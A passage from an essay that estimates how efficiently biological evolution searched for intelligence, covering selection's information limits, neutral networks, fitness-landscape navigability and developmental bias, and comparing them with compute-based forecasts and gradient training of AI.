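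Worden also argues that recombination can't make a better phenotype spread any faster once it exists, which is true of a single improvement. But the sense organ takes 1,300 generations only because its ten stages happen one after another. If each part were useful by itself, recombination would let all ten spread at once through different families and then combine in their descendants. The 40 bits would then take about 130 generations, or 0.3 bits per generation. How much recombination speeds up the search therefore depends on how many improvements are useful on their own.

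### A limit that grows with population size

Hledík and colleagues proved a limit that doesn't depend on how genes combine. They compare two sets of probabilities for the same possible outcomes, one for a population evolving with selection and one for the same population without it. The information is the divergence between the two:

D = Σ ψ × log₂(ψ / φ)

Here ψ is the probability of an outcome with selection, φ is its probability without selection, and the sum covers all outcomes. For a gene with two versions that would be equally common without selection, D is one bit if selection makes the good version certain. If selection only raises its probability to 75 per cent, D is 0.75 × log₂(1.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.5), or 0.19 bits.

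The outcomes can be traits, genotypes or states of the whole population. Selection can't specify a trait more precisely than the genotypes behind it, or genotypes more precisely than the state of the population. A limit on information at the population level therefore also applies to genotypes and traits.

We can measure how strongly selection acts by treating reproduction as a lottery in which each member of a new generation draws its parent. Every adult has the same chance of being drawn if there is no selection, but selection gives fitter adults better chances. The cost of selection, C, is the divergence between the lotteries with and without selection. It is zero if all adults are equally fit, and one bit if half of them leave no offspring while the rest reproduce equally. C is closely related to the variation in fitness. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of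 evolutionary change* (2012) had already shown that this variation is equivalent to the information a population gains about its environment.

A new generation of N individuals involves N draws, or 2N if each has two parents chosen with selection. The limit is therefore

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

where k is 1 for asexual and 2 for sexual reproduction. For a population of 10,000 that reproduces sexually, with C at a modest 0.03, this allows 600 bits per generation. In a million generations it would allow 6 × 10^8 bits, a tenth of what the human genome can hold. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, since some selection was probably stronger and less economical, and changes in the environment could have reversed earlier adaptation.

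The population size N doesn't appear in Kimura's or Worden's limits, and an extreme case shows why. Suppose that one individual in 100 has a helpful mutation and all the others are sterile. Every draw in the lottery then lands on the mutant, and the mutation takes over in one generation. C is log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, so the formula allows 660 bits. But all 100 draws had the same result. By chance alone, the mutation would have had a 1 in 100 chance of eventually taking over, and raising that to certainty adds only 6.6 bits, or one bit per unit of C. The other 99 per cent of the 660 bits made the mutation spread quickly, which adds nothing to the information that remains at the end.

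Under weak selection, very little of the cost of selection goes into making the mutation spread faster. The mutation spreads or disappears mostly by luck, with slightly better odds of spreading than it would have without selection, and the population can gain up to N bits per unit of cost. One gene selected this weakly stores very little information, but selection can act on thousands of them at once, and many real traits depend on large numbers of genes with small effects. Kimura and Worden used deterministic models, which leave out luck, and Hledík and colleagues found that the resulting limits were too strict by a factor of N.

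### Keeping information

Mutation damages stored information, so selection also has to preserve what it has already added. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genes, each with a good and a bad version. Each good version raised fitness by 1 per cent. Offspring took each gene at random from one of two parents, and each gene had a 1 in 2,000 chance of mutating to its other version.

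The simulation started from random genomes. Selection raised the share of good gene versions until mutation balanced it, and then maintained 88 bits of information. Each gene was in its good version only about two-thirds of the time and held about 0.09 bits. The cost of selection was just 0.0012 bits per generation, which would have maintained fewer than two bits under the paper's formula for strong selection. In a larger simulation with 10,000 genes, the population maintained less information at any given cost without recombination.

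These results help explain why a well-known argument about genome size fails. Yudkowsky reasoned in 2007 that selection has to remove harmful mutations as fast as copying errors introduce them. Removing each new mutation takes about one death, whether the mutation is very harmful and kills its first carrier or is mild and spreads to many carriers before it kills one. Mammals make about one error per 10^8 letters copied, and selection has about one bit to work with each generation. Yudkowsky concluded that selection could protect at most 10^8 letters, so everything meaningful in the human genome had to fit in 25 megabytes.

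Yudkowsky then checked the argument with a simulation and got a different answer. The amount of information that selection could protect was inversely proportional to the square of the mutation rate, so selection could protect a hundred times as much if the rate fell tenfold. In *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, Yudkowsky traced the argument's mistake to its assumption about how many mutations one death can remove. Suppose that animals carry an average of 10,000 mildly harmful mutations, with a standard deviation of 100. If the half with the most mutations dies, the survivors carry about 80 fewer than the original average. There is one death for each survivor, so each death removes about 80 more mutations than a random death would. Recombination then produces new offspring with unusually many or few mutations, which lets selection keep removing them this way.

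The commenter Fly had made the same point with two stags, one that inherited many good gene versions and one that inherited many bad ones. If the second fails to mate, many bad versions disappear at once. Watkins derived the inverse-square rule mathematically, and also found that in asexual populations the information grows only with the inverse of the mutation rate, multiplied by the logarithm of the population size, so Yudkowsky's reasoning is much closer to the truth there.

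The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection in the comments, about the meaning of "information". In his example, a program grows by random additions and copying, and a programmer may correct only K bits. The finished program contains K bits of deliberate choice, yet nearly all of its code may do something useful. Yudkowsky replied that every useful letter still needs protection from copying errors, however it got there. Aaronson accepted that this argument was stronger, but pointed out that it could fail if genes can compensate for one another's errors.

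The genome may still contain no more than 25 megabytes of information, even though the argument for that limit failed. By the formula for weak selection, a population of 10,000 with mammalian mutation rates could maintain about 10^12 bits per unit of cost, far more than the genome can hold. The length of the genome, the interactions between genes and the share of selection that is strong therefore probably matter more than mutation rates. Yudkowsky still thought that an average of about one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution, since biologists don't see species gaining thousands of bits in a generation.

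### FLOP per bit

Worden estimates that animals have gone through about 100 million generations in the past 500 million years. Species that breed once a year would have had 500 million, so a range of 10^8 to 10^9 generations is reasonable. At one bit per generation, the lineage leading to humans could have gained 10^8 to 10^9 bits. Dividing 10^41 FLOP by this range gives 10^32 to 10^33 FLOP per bit. The table repeats the division with the looser limits.

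| Limit | Bits per generation | Total bits | FLOP per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly one bit per generation | 1 | 10^8 to 10^9 | 10^32 to 10^33 |
| Hledík and colleagues, with N = 10,000 and C = 0.03 | 600 | 6 × 10^10 to 6 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^30 |
| MacKay's model, with G = 10^8 | 5,000 | 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^29 |

The totals in the last two rows can't all be in our DNA, because the human genome has room for only 6 × 10^9 bits. Even a full genome would have taken about 2 × 10^31 FLOP per bit. The dispute over the speed limit therefore matters more for how fast selection could have added information than for how much the genome now holds. Under either of the looser limits, a lineage could have filled its genome in a small fraction of the available time, so something other than the speed limit must have restricted how much information it accumulated.

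The choice of which animals to include makes a bigger difference. The 10^41 FLOP estimate covers nervous systems in every lineage, but the bits are counted for only one genome. Counting only our own ancestors' nervous systems, at roughly 10^32 to 10^35 FLOP, gives 10^23 to 10^27 FLOP per bit if selection adds one bit per generation. Including the information gained by other species would also lower the FLOP per bit, although related species share much of that information and nobody knows the total.

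The limit proved by Hledík and colleagues also implies a minimum amount of computation per bit. If C is 0.03, each sexually produced animal can add at most 0.06 bits. The minimum is then about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per bit for worms that perform 10^10 FLOP in a lifetime, and about 2 × 10^25 for humans, who perform 10^24. Evolution's 10^32 FLOP per bit is far above the minimum for worms, partly because many animals in a vast population test the same variants.

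This gap supports Cotra's suggestion that wild populations are larger than an efficient search would need, so evolution's total computation may be a loose bound even for a search that uses only mutation, recombination and selection. But a developer couldn't test the genes for a human brain in worms, so some bits of information would take more computation to gain than those that can be tested in worms.

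The figure of 10^32 to 10^33 FLOP also covers information of every kind. Worden assigns a tenth of a bit per generation to the nervous system, which would allow at most ten million bits of brain design in 100 million generations, at 10^34 FLOP per bit. The figure also leaves out information that selection added and the lineage later lost. Guttenberg (2021), in *Evolutionary rates of information gain and decay in fluctuating environments*, simulated populations in changing environments and found that they lost information about the old environment while adapting to the new one. Larger populations gained information faster and generally lost it more slowly. An animal's ancestors may have gained the same bits many times, and each gain would have required more computation.

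Finally, a total in bits doesn't show how hard each bit was to find. In Worden's example, one animal in 16 already has the right combination at the start of each stage, so selection can begin immediately. If no animal has it, the population must wait for mutation to produce it, which could happen quickly or take millions of generations.

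## How neutral networks and landscape shape set the length of the search

How long a population waits for a useful mutation depends on how many sequences would work and how near the closest one is. There are 4^L possible DNA sequences of L letters. According to *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014), the average bacterial gene has about 1,000 letters, which allows 4^1000, or about 10^602, sequences. Baum's count of all the creatures that have ever lived is far smaller, and so is the number of bacteria. If there had always been 5 × 10^30 bacteria, as there are today, and they had divided every 20 minutes for 3.5 billion years, there would have been about 5 × 10^44 cells, enough to try every sequence of 74 letters once.

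Blind sampling can work if enough sequences have the desired function. Chatterjee and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bartel and Szostak found a new ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction, in a pool of random RNA. But a function that needs particular letters at just 100 positions occurs in one sequence in 4^100, or about 10^60, so even 10^44 random trials would almost certainly miss it. Evolution has better odds because offspring are near-copies of parents that survived, so it mostly tests sequences close to ones that already work. Its odds therefore depend heavily on what those nearby sequences do.

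### Many sequences, one shape

Biologists first worked this out for RNA, a strand made of four kinds of letter (A, C, G and U) that folds back on itself because A pairs with U, and G pairs with C or, more weakly, with U. A computer can predict the pattern of pairs from the sequence, so researchers can study the whole route from genotype to phenotype. In 1994, Peter Schuster, Walter Fontana and colleagues did this and found far more sequences than shapes. Sequences with the same shape formed neutral networks that stretched across sequence space, and most common shapes lay within a fairly small number of mutations of any starting sequence.

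A toy strand of eight letters shows how a neutral network works. Suppose the strand forms a "left" hairpin if letter 1 can pair with letter 7 and letter 2 with letter 6. It forms a "right" hairpin if letter 2 can pair with letter 8 and letter 3 with letter 7. If both are possible, it forms the left one, and if neither is, it stays open. Of the 65,536 possible sequences, 9,216 form the left hairpin, 7,616 form the right one, and the rest stay open.

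Now suppose that open strands are useless and the right hairpin works better than the left. A population with the sequence GGAAACCA has the left hairpin, and no single mutation gives it the right one, because neither of the pairs it would need is in place. But it can get there in three steps without ever losing its hairpin:

| Sequence | Mutation | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| GGAAACCA | – | Left |
| GGAAACCC | Letter 8, A to C | Left |
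| GGGAACCC | Letter 3, A to G | Left |
| AGGAACCC | Letter 1, G to A | Right |

The first two mutations are neutral, so they can spread only by drift. The third would have destroyed the hairpin in the original sequence, but after the first two it produces a better one.

The original sequence has 24 neighbours, of which 14 (58 per cent) also form the left hairpin. This fraction is the sequence's robustness. If shapes were assigned to sequences at random, only about 14 per cent of the neighbours would have the same shape. Greenbury, Schaper and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Correlations Greatly Increase Mutational Robustness*, found a much larger difference in models of RNA and proteins, often several orders of magnitude, and thought evolution might be impossible without it.

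However, some sequences with the same shape are out of reach. Turning a G–C pair into a C–G pair takes two mutations, and the first breaks the pair. The left-hairpin sequences therefore form four separate neutral networks of 2,304 sequences each, and a population that needs its hairpin to survive has to stay in the network where it started.

### How robustness can help innovation

A robust phenotype can help evolution innovate, even though a mutation that leaves the phenotype unchanged can't improve it. Andreas Wagner explained why in 2008 by separating the robustness of a sequence from that of a phenotype. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reviews this distinction. A robust sequence has few new phenotypes among its own neighbours, but a robust phenotype usually has a large neutral network, whose members have many different phenotypes among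 their neighbours. A population that spreads over the network can therefore find more new phenotypes.

Populations also tend to become more robust without direct selection for it. Erik van Nimwegen and colleagues showed in 1999 that a population drifting over a neutral network gathers in its best-connected parts, because individuals elsewhere lose more of their offspring to harmful mutations. But too much robustness can slow adaptation, as Jeremy Draghi and colleagues found in 2010. In the toy example, an improvement takes two neutral mutations followed by one that changes the phenotype. If a fraction q of mutations is neutral, the chance of getting two neutral ones and then a non-neutral one is q² × (1 − q). That chance is about 1 per cent when 10 per cent of mutations are neutral, 15 per cent when two-thirds are, and 5 per cent when 95 per cent are.

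Drift is still a slow way to reach any particular sequence. A specified neutral change spreads through the whole population about as often as it arises in a single copy of the gene, whatever the population's size. At the mammalian rate of one error per 10^8 letters, changing a given letter to one particular alternative would take about 300 million generations on average, about as long as the whole history of nervous systems. Neutral networks help much more when many different neutral changes would open a route to an improvement, or when the population is so large that a few individuals carry the right changes by chance.

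### How often an uphill path exists

Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert, in *The structure of genotype-phenotype maps makes fitness landscapes navigable*, measured how much these networks help. They gave each phenotype a random fitness, chose a start and a target phenotype, and gave the target the highest fitness. Then they looked for a path of single mutations from start to target that never lowered fitness. The fraction of pairs with such a path is the landscape's "navigability".

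They also tested whether it mattered that neighbouring sequences tend to share a phenotype, by swapping phenotypes between randomly chosen sequences. Each phenotype kept the same number of sequences, but its sequences no longer clustered together.

| Model | Navigability | After swapping |
|---|---|---|
| RNA of 12 letters | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Protein complexes (8-letter genotypes) | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Proteins that fold into a 5 × 5 square | 0.995 | 0.10 |
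| Proteins that fold into a 3 × 3 × 3 cube | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Proteins of 20 or 25 units with no fixed outline | 0.004 to 0.013 | not tested |

Swapping made little difference to the protein complexes, because there were only 14 of them and each sequence had 56 neighbours, so nearly any phenotype was close by anyway. In the other three models, clustering accounted for most of the navigability. The last row shows that navigability isn't guaranteed. In that row's models, about 98 per cent of sequences have no stable fold, and each stable fold has only five to eight sequences on average.

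The number of directions in which a gene can mutate also matters. A drawing of a fitness landscape has only two horizontal dimensions, but a gene of 1,000 letters has 3,000 neighbours, and any of them may offer a way around a valley. When Greenbury and colleagues allowed only some of the letters to mutate, navigability fell sharply.

*Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps* gives a rule for the probability that a neutral network is a fitness peak. If the network borders E other phenotypes and all fitnesses are random, it is a peak only when its own phenotype is the fittest of the E + 1, which has a probability of 1 / (E + 1). A network with one neighbouring phenotype has a 1 in 2 chance of being a peak, and a network with 99 has a 1 in 100 chance. Peaks on well-connected networks are also higher. If fitness is equally likely to take any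 value from 0 to 1, the average height is 0.67 for a peak with one neighbouring phenotype and 0.99 for a peak with 99.

An uphill path may exist without a population ever finding it. For natural RNA molecules of 20 to 40 letters, Greenbury and colleagues found a path in almost every search that ran to completion, and in 27 to 63 per cent of completed searches when they ruled out neutral mutations. (At 40 letters, half of the searches with neutral mutations ran out of computing time, so that figure is less certain.) They then simulated populations of competing variants. When fitness was assigned at random, the populations reached the target by such a path in about 30 per cent of completed runs at 20 letters and almost never at 40. When fitness depended on how closely a shape resembled the target, they succeeded at every length. A path is therefore much easier to find if similar phenotypes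 have similar fitness. This is plausible for many traits, but the random landscapes were designed to exclude it.

Chemistry also affects the search. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* compared the real pairing rule with nine invented ones. On average, more than 80 per cent of simulated populations reached the highest fitness under the real rule, and only two of the invented rules matched it. Part of evolution's efficiency may therefore come from the properties of the molecules it acted on.

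### The landscape of a bacterial gene

In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues measured a real landscape, using a gene from the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The gene encodes an enzyme that the bacterium needs and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. The researchers edited nine letters of the gene in every possible way, which gave 4^9, or 262,144, variants. They then grew all the bacteria together in the antibiotic and sequenced the gene before and after. The change in how common each variant was gave them the fitness of 99.7 per cent of the variants.

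The enzyme failed to work in 93 per cent of the variants. The rest of the landscape was very rugged, with 514 peaks, about as many as a random landscape would have. Of these, 408 were less fit than the normal gene, and only 74 had high fitness. But uphill paths led to a typical high peak from 93,597 variants, and to a typical low peak from only 28. Of the shortest routes to a high peak, 86 per cent were uphill all the way from two mutations away, 21 per cent from five and 1 per cent from nine. Even 1 per cent leaves many routes, because nine mutations can occur in 362,880 orders. More than 75 per cent of simulated populations ended on a high peak.

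Researchers found similar patterns in the landscape of TetR, a bacterial protein that switches genes off. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* reports that the shortest uphill paths to the landscape's high peaks averaged 7.5 mutations, two more than the direct distance. Detours in Papkou's landscape added less than one mutation on average.

Srivastava and colleagues warn against reading too much into the number of variants from which a peak is reachable. They cite a 2026 result by Oros and Krug that even in a completely random landscape with four letters, uphill paths lead to the average peak from 53 per cent of all long sequences. Many of those paths are ones a population would hardly ever take. The share of populations that reach a high peak is better evidence, and in some landscapes that share is low. In a model of body shapes called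 biomorphs, few simulated populations reached the target. Most ended on a lower peak, and many of the others were still wandering on a plateau after a million steps.

Papkou's result also has a narrower scope than its size suggests. Papkou and colleagues analysed only about half of the variants, because they removed non-working ones with no working neighbours. Selection could not have guided a population that started at one of those. The rest of the gene already encoded a good enzyme, so the experiment shows how easily evolution can improve a working gene at three of its amino acids. It is much weaker evidence about how easily evolution could find the gene in the first place.

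### Why common and simple phenotypes appear first

Neutral networks vary enormously in size. Suppose a phenotype needs particular letters at k positions and the other L − k positions can hold anything. Then a fraction 4^−k of all sequences has the phenotype, and its robustness is 1 − k/L. A phenotype that needs 10 particular letters is about a trillion times more common than one that needs 30. It is also more robust, at 90 per cent rather than 70 per cent in a sequence of 100 letters. In models of RNA and proteins, robustness also falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of rarity.

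Differences this large can matter more than differences in fitness. In 2014, Schaper and Louis simulated populations on a large neutral network and found that the populations discovered common phenotypes orders of magnitude faster than rare ones. Srivastava and colleagues describe how a common phenotype could take over even when a fitter, rarer one was also a single mutation away. Schaper and Louis called this the "arrival of the frequent".

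Suppose that a population of 100,000 can improve in two ways. One birth in 10,000 produces a common variant with a 1 per cent advantage, and one in ten billion produces a rare variant with a 10 per cent advantage. The common variant appears ten times per generation and takes over within a few thousand generations. The rare one appears once every 100,000 generations. By then the population is on a different neutral network, where the rare variant may no longer be one mutation away.

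Common phenotypes also tend to be simple, meaning that a short set of instructions can describe them. A ring of six identical proteins requires instructions only for one protein and how it joins its neighbours, whereas an irregular cluster requires instructions for every part. If each instruction takes up a few letters of the genome, the ring leaves more letters free to vary, so more sequences produce it. Johnston and colleagues argued in 2022 that this is why so many biological structures are symmetrical. Selection may also favour symmetry, but symmetrical variants would arise more often even without selection.

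Natural RNA provides good evidence for this. Srivastava and colleagues cite work by Dingle and colleagues, who folded random sequences by computer and found that the results closely matched the properties of natural RNA. Evolution seems to have found what it needed among the most common shapes. For traits like these, a rerun of evolution would probably produce similar results, so luck would matter less.

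### Would a brain count as common or rare?

Nobody has mapped genotypes to brains, so any estimate of how rare general intelligence is among possible genomes is speculative. Very few of those genomes would produce a brain capable of it. If its design takes ten million bits, the most that Worden's figures allow, a random genome would produce such a brain with a probability of 2^−10,000,000, or about 1 in 10^3,000,000. But every complex organ is extremely rare by this standard, including eyes, which evolved many times.

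A more useful question is which changes are common among the mutants of an animal that already has a brain. A human brain has something like 10^14 synapses, and the genome can hold at most six billion bits, so genes can't specify the connections one by one. They must instead encode rules that each produce many connections. The brain is therefore simple compared with an arbitrary network of the same size, and one mutation can change a whole region, for example by letting cells divide for longer. If general intelligence mostly requires more of the tissue that mammals already had, it may have been a common phenotype among their mutants, but it was probably rare if it also requires a new circuit that is useless until many parts are in place.

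*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* gives one reason to think that general abilities might be easier to evolve than specialised ones. It examines three theories under which thinking is easy because evolution has already equipped the mind with suitable shortcuts or modules. It proves that no efficient procedure, including evolution, can reliably find the right equipment in every case. Selecting for general-purpose problem-solving is tractable, however, because the brain does the hard work itself. The result concerns the worst case in a formal model, and the paper allows that general intelligence could have been impossible to evolve for other reasons.

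### How long the search takes in theory

Mathematicians have proved that evolution takes very little time under some assumptions about the landscape and practically forever under others.

Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, model evolution as guessing a word of L letters from an alphabet of K. A player who has to get the whole word right in one go needs K^L rounds on average. If the player keeps each correct letter and guesses only the others again, the number of rounds is only about

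log L / log(K / (K − 1))

In their example, a "letter" is one of 20,000 genes, and each gene has a 1 in 40 chance of improving per round. The number of wrong letters falls by a fortieth each round, so after about 390 rounds fewer than one is left. Including a constant that they leave out of the example raises this to 414. Guessing all the letters at once would take 40^20,000 rounds, or about 10^32,000.

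The figure of 1 in 40 assumes 250 new mutations per gene per year in a population with a million births, with one mutation in 10,000 being helpful. Each round is therefore one year, and no real population could replace 20,000 genes in 390 years. Helpful mutations take many generations to spread, and most disappear by chance first. Freethought Blogs' *There's plenty of time for evolution* (2010) points out that the model also overestimates the time needed in one respect, because evolution doesn't have to match one exact target. The crucial assumption is that each gene can improve independently of the others. If that holds, the number of genes hardly affects the length of the search.

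Chatterjee and colleagues assume the opposite. In their basic model, a target region surrounds one ideal sequence, and fitness is the same everywhere outside that region, so a population there can only drift. A random DNA sequence differs from the ideal at three-quarters of its positions on average. Drift tends to carry a sequence that is closer than this away from the ideal, because more of its possible mutations increase the distance than reduce it. If 10 letters in a sequence of 1,000 are wrong, the next mutation has a 1 in 300 chance of fixing one of them and a 99 in 100 chance of changing a correct letter.

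The expected time therefore grows exponentially with length unless the target region is enormous. Suppose the region includes every 1,000-letter sequence that matches the ideal in at least half of its positions. Only about one sequence in 10^64 qualifies, so a drifting population would need roughly 10^64 steps. Running many searches in parallel doesn't help much, because a million independent searches are at most a million times faster than one. They also cite results showing that recombination can't shorten the search enough to matter here.

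Their solution is a starting point that is regenerated repeatedly. Genes sometimes duplicate, and the spare copy can change while the original goes on working. If each new copy starts k mutations from the target, most copies drift away, but a few get the right mutations straight away. A gene of 1,000 letters has 3,000 possible single-letter changes, so with k = 2 the chance is 2 × 1/3,000 × 1/3,000, or one in 4.5 million, which is well within reach of a large population. With k = 5 it is one in 2 × 10^15. The number of attempts needed grows only as a power of the gene's length, but it rises steeply with k.

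In *A critique of Chatterjee et al., The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014), the biologist Claus Wilke argues that this is circular, because the first result assumes away the slopes that guide real populations and the second merely describes a landscape on which evolution can succeed. Wilke cites an estimate that 18 human genes have arisen from non-coding DNA since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, along with evidence from laboratory evolution. This is strong evidence that some innovations are easy, but it can't show that all of them were, because biologists can study only the innovations that occurred. Wilke also thinks the main open problem is how close together different successful phenotypes lie in the space of genotypes, which the theorems don't determine.

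A search can also take exponentially long when there is a slope to follow all the way. Suppose that three genetic switches have these fitnesses:

000 (0), 001 (1), 011 (2), 010 (3), 110 (4), 111 (5), 101 (6), 100 (7)

Each combination differs from the next by one switch, so a population can climb from the worst to the best in seven steps, visiting every combination. It could also get there in one step by flipping the first switch. With 20 switches arranged the same way, the long route has over a million steps. Always taking the steepest step avoids the long route here, but that strategy fails on other landscapes. Srivastava and colleagues quote an example from Artem Kaznatcheev's 2019 work in which a population with only 120 genes, and a new mutation taking over every second, would need longer than the age of the universe to reach the single peak.

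Some landscapes have no short uphill route. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) proved that this can happen even when each gene's contribution depends on only two others. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) constructed such a landscape with an even simpler pattern of interactions, a chain of small groups of genes. From one starting point in it, every uphill path is exponentially long. The difficulty comes from hill-climbing itself, since algorithms that don't search step by step can quickly find the best combination in landscapes like this.

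| Assumption about the landscape | Time to reach the target or peak |
|---|---|
| All sites improve independently and in parallel (Wilf and Ewens) | Grows with the logarithm of length |
| Each gene has a best version whatever the others are (Kaznatcheev) | At most n single steps for n genes |
| Interactions between genes form a tree (Kaznatcheev and Volgering) | At most n(n + 1)/2 steps |
| No slope outside the target region (Chatterjee and colleagues) | Exponential, unless the region is enormous |
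| No slope, but copies keep starting close to the target (Chatterjee and colleagues) | A power of the length |
| A slope everywhere, with interactions that force long detours (Kaznatcheev) | Exponential in the worst case |

The worst cases in the last row matter less for intelligence than they seem to, because researchers designed them to be difficult and nobody knows whether nature contains any. They also concern the time to reach a peak, and human intelligence doesn't have to be a peak. A population on an endless slope keeps improving and may become intelligent enough for an AI developer's purposes along the way. A plateau like the one in Chatterjee's model is a more serious obstacle, because a population on it makes no progress until it happens to find the edge.

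### What this does to the bound

Simulating plateaus would take a lot of computation. All the nematodes alive at one time perform about 10^31 FLOP in a two-week lifetime, so a million generations on a plateau use about 10^37 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the evolution anchor. If much of evolution's computation took place on plateaus, a developer who could provide a slope would save most of it, for instance by rewarding partial success at a task that improved fitness only when complete.

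It is less certain that using a smaller population would reduce the computation needed. *Open-ended Neuroevolution* contrasts the small populations and strong selection of most evolutionary computing with nature's huge populations, weak selection and abundant neutral mutations. Small populations under strong selection quickly find good solutions to well-defined problems but tend to miss unexpected ones. However, Srivastava and colleagues cite simulations by Servajean and Bitbol in which the first fitness peak a population reached was often highest at intermediate population sizes. The best size depends on the landscape, so Cotra's suggestion that wild populations were larger than necessary is plausible but unproven.

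Navigability affects the comparison with AI training less than one might expect. It makes evolution astronomically better than random sampling, but the factor r compares evolution with gradient-based training, which also moves by small steps through a space with a huge number of dimensions. Anything that makes good solutions easy to reach by small steps could help both.

Neural networks have neutral networks too, because many different parameter settings compute exactly the same function. In a layer of 1,000 units, for example, swapping two units along with their connections doesn't change the function, so every function has up to 1,000!, or about 10^2,568, equivalent arrangements from this source alone. Some functions also have far more settings than others. In 2025, Chris Mingard and colleagues studied networks that learned to sort strings of zeros and ones into two classes. With random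 parameters, the networks computed simple functions much more often than complicated ones. This bias was strong enough to offset the exponentially larger number of complicated functions. When the researchers initialised the parameters in a way that weakened the bias, the trained networks did worse on new examples that followed a simple pattern.

Random mutation and gradient-based training therefore both seem to tend toward simple results, although neither favours simplicity as such. If general intelligence is a simple phenotype that both can reach by small improvements, the shape of the landscape gives training no special advantage, and r depends mainly on how much better a gradient is than a random mutation for choosing the next step. The two methods differ more on plateaus. A population can drift across a plateau by neutral mutation, whereas a gradient of exactly zero gives no direction.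 Developers usually avoid this problem by choosing an error measure that changes with every slight improvement, such as one based on the probability that a language model assigns to the correct next word.

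## How development shapes the variation that selection works on

Just as an RNA strand gets its shape by folding, an animal gets its shape through development, in which a fertilised egg divides into many kinds of cells that arrange themselves into a body. A mutation can change the body only by changing this process, and development turns random mutations into some phenotypes far more often than others, which biologists call developmental bias. This bias would make evolution's search more efficient if the phenotypes it makes more likely were often useful.

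### The same genes in very different bodies

The main finding of evolutionary developmental biology, or "evo-devo", is that very different animals build their bodies with many of the same genes. Hox genes are the best-known example. Each Hox gene is active in a particular stretch of the embryo between head and tail, where its protein switches other genes on or off. A mutation that activates the wrong Hox gene in a fruit fly's head can give the fly legs in place of antennae.

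The gene Pax6 plays a similar role in starting eye growth in flies, mice and humans. In 1995, Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on the fly's version in other parts of developing flies, and eyes grew on their wings, legs and antennae. The mouse version also produced eyes, but they were fly eyes. The gene therefore starts a process that thousands of other genes carry out, and contains no description of an eye itself. Erden (2025) uses such an experiment in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* to argue that evolution can put an existing structure in a new place without evolving it from scratch.

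The experiments show that a single genetic change can produce a large, well-organised structure. They don't show that large changes are usually helpful, because these flies were worse off than normal ones.

### Facilitated variation

Gerhart and Kirschner (2007), in *The Theory of Facilitated Variation*, explain how random mutations could produce useful changes in bodies so often. Animals share a large set of "core processes", such as how cells move, divide and signal to one another. Most mutations that alter these processes are lethal, and the processes have changed little in over 500 million years. Evolution has mostly changed when, where and how strongly cells use them. This may be why humans have only 20,000 to 25,000 genes, about as many as a sea anemone and roughly five times as many as the bacterium *E. coli*.

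Such changes are easy partly because of what Gerhart and Kirschner call weak regulatory linkage, in which a simple signal triggers a complex response that is already in place. In an early vertebrate embryo, some cells would become nervous tissue if a signal didn't stop them. Nearby cells release proteins that block this signal, and a nervous system begins to form. The proteins carry no instructions for building it, so a mutation can change where or when the nervous system forms without redesigning it.

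Development is also modular, meaning that parts of the body can change separately. A vertebrate embryo has perhaps 200 compartments, each with its own combination of active regulatory genes. The same kind of bone-forming cells produce ribs in the chest but not in the neck, because different Hox genes are active in the two regions. A mutation that affects only one compartment is less likely to damage the rest of the animal.

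The most important part of the theory for brains is a group of "exploratory processes", which make many attempts and keep the successful ones. Blood vessels, for example, grow towards cells short of oxygen, wherever those cells are. So when a limb evolves longer bones, its muscles, nerves and blood vessels adjust as the animal grows, without mutations of their own.

How much adjustment during growth speeds up the search depends on whether partial changes would have been useful. As a made-up example, suppose a longer limb needs changes in bone, muscle, nerves and blood vessels, and one birth in a million has a mutation for each change. With adjustment during growth, one of these mutations is enough. If every change helps by itself, evolution would otherwise need four such mutations, which could arise one at a time. If none helps without the others, all four would otherwise have to occur in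 the same birth, which would happen once in 10^24 births rather than once in a million.

One species of Darwin's finch has a deep, heavy beak for cracking seeds, and another has a small, pointed one. Clifford Tabin's research group found that a signalling protein called Bmp appears earlier and in larger amounts in the heavy beak. When the researchers added Bmp to the developing beaks of chicken embryos, the chicks grew deep, broad beaks whose parts fitted together and joined the head properly. More of another protein, calmodulin, made beaks longer. Changes in the levels of two proteins thus account for much of a difference that might otherwise seem to need many separate mutations in the beak, skull and muscles.

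### How a larger brain gets its wiring

Nerve cells connect through long fibres called axons. According to Gerhart and Kirschner, the developing spinal cord sends out more axons than the body needs, and they grow in random directions. Those that reach a muscle or another target receive a protein that keeps them alive, and the rest shrink back. The brain similarly produces too many connections and removes the weaker ones. This process continues after birth through experience.

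In 1978, Martha Constantine-Paton and Margaret Law showed how flexible this wiring is by transplanting a third eye into frog embryos. A frog's eyes normally connect to opposite sides of the brain. The third eye's axons grew into a region that already received axons from a normal eye, and the two sets divided it into alternating stripes. Normal frogs have no such stripes, so frogs could not have evolved genetic instructions for making them. In later experiments, Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. Many cells there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual part of the brain do.

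The same growth rules can therefore wire a brain with twice as many cells without new mutations to specify the extra connections. These experiments are weaker evidence about intelligence, because a larger brain can be properly connected without being more capable.

### The last steps to the human brain

In 1995, Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington compared the brains of 131 species of primates, bats and insect-eating mammals. They could predict the size of most brain regions accurately from the size of the whole brain. Regions whose neurons form later in development made up a larger share of bigger brains.

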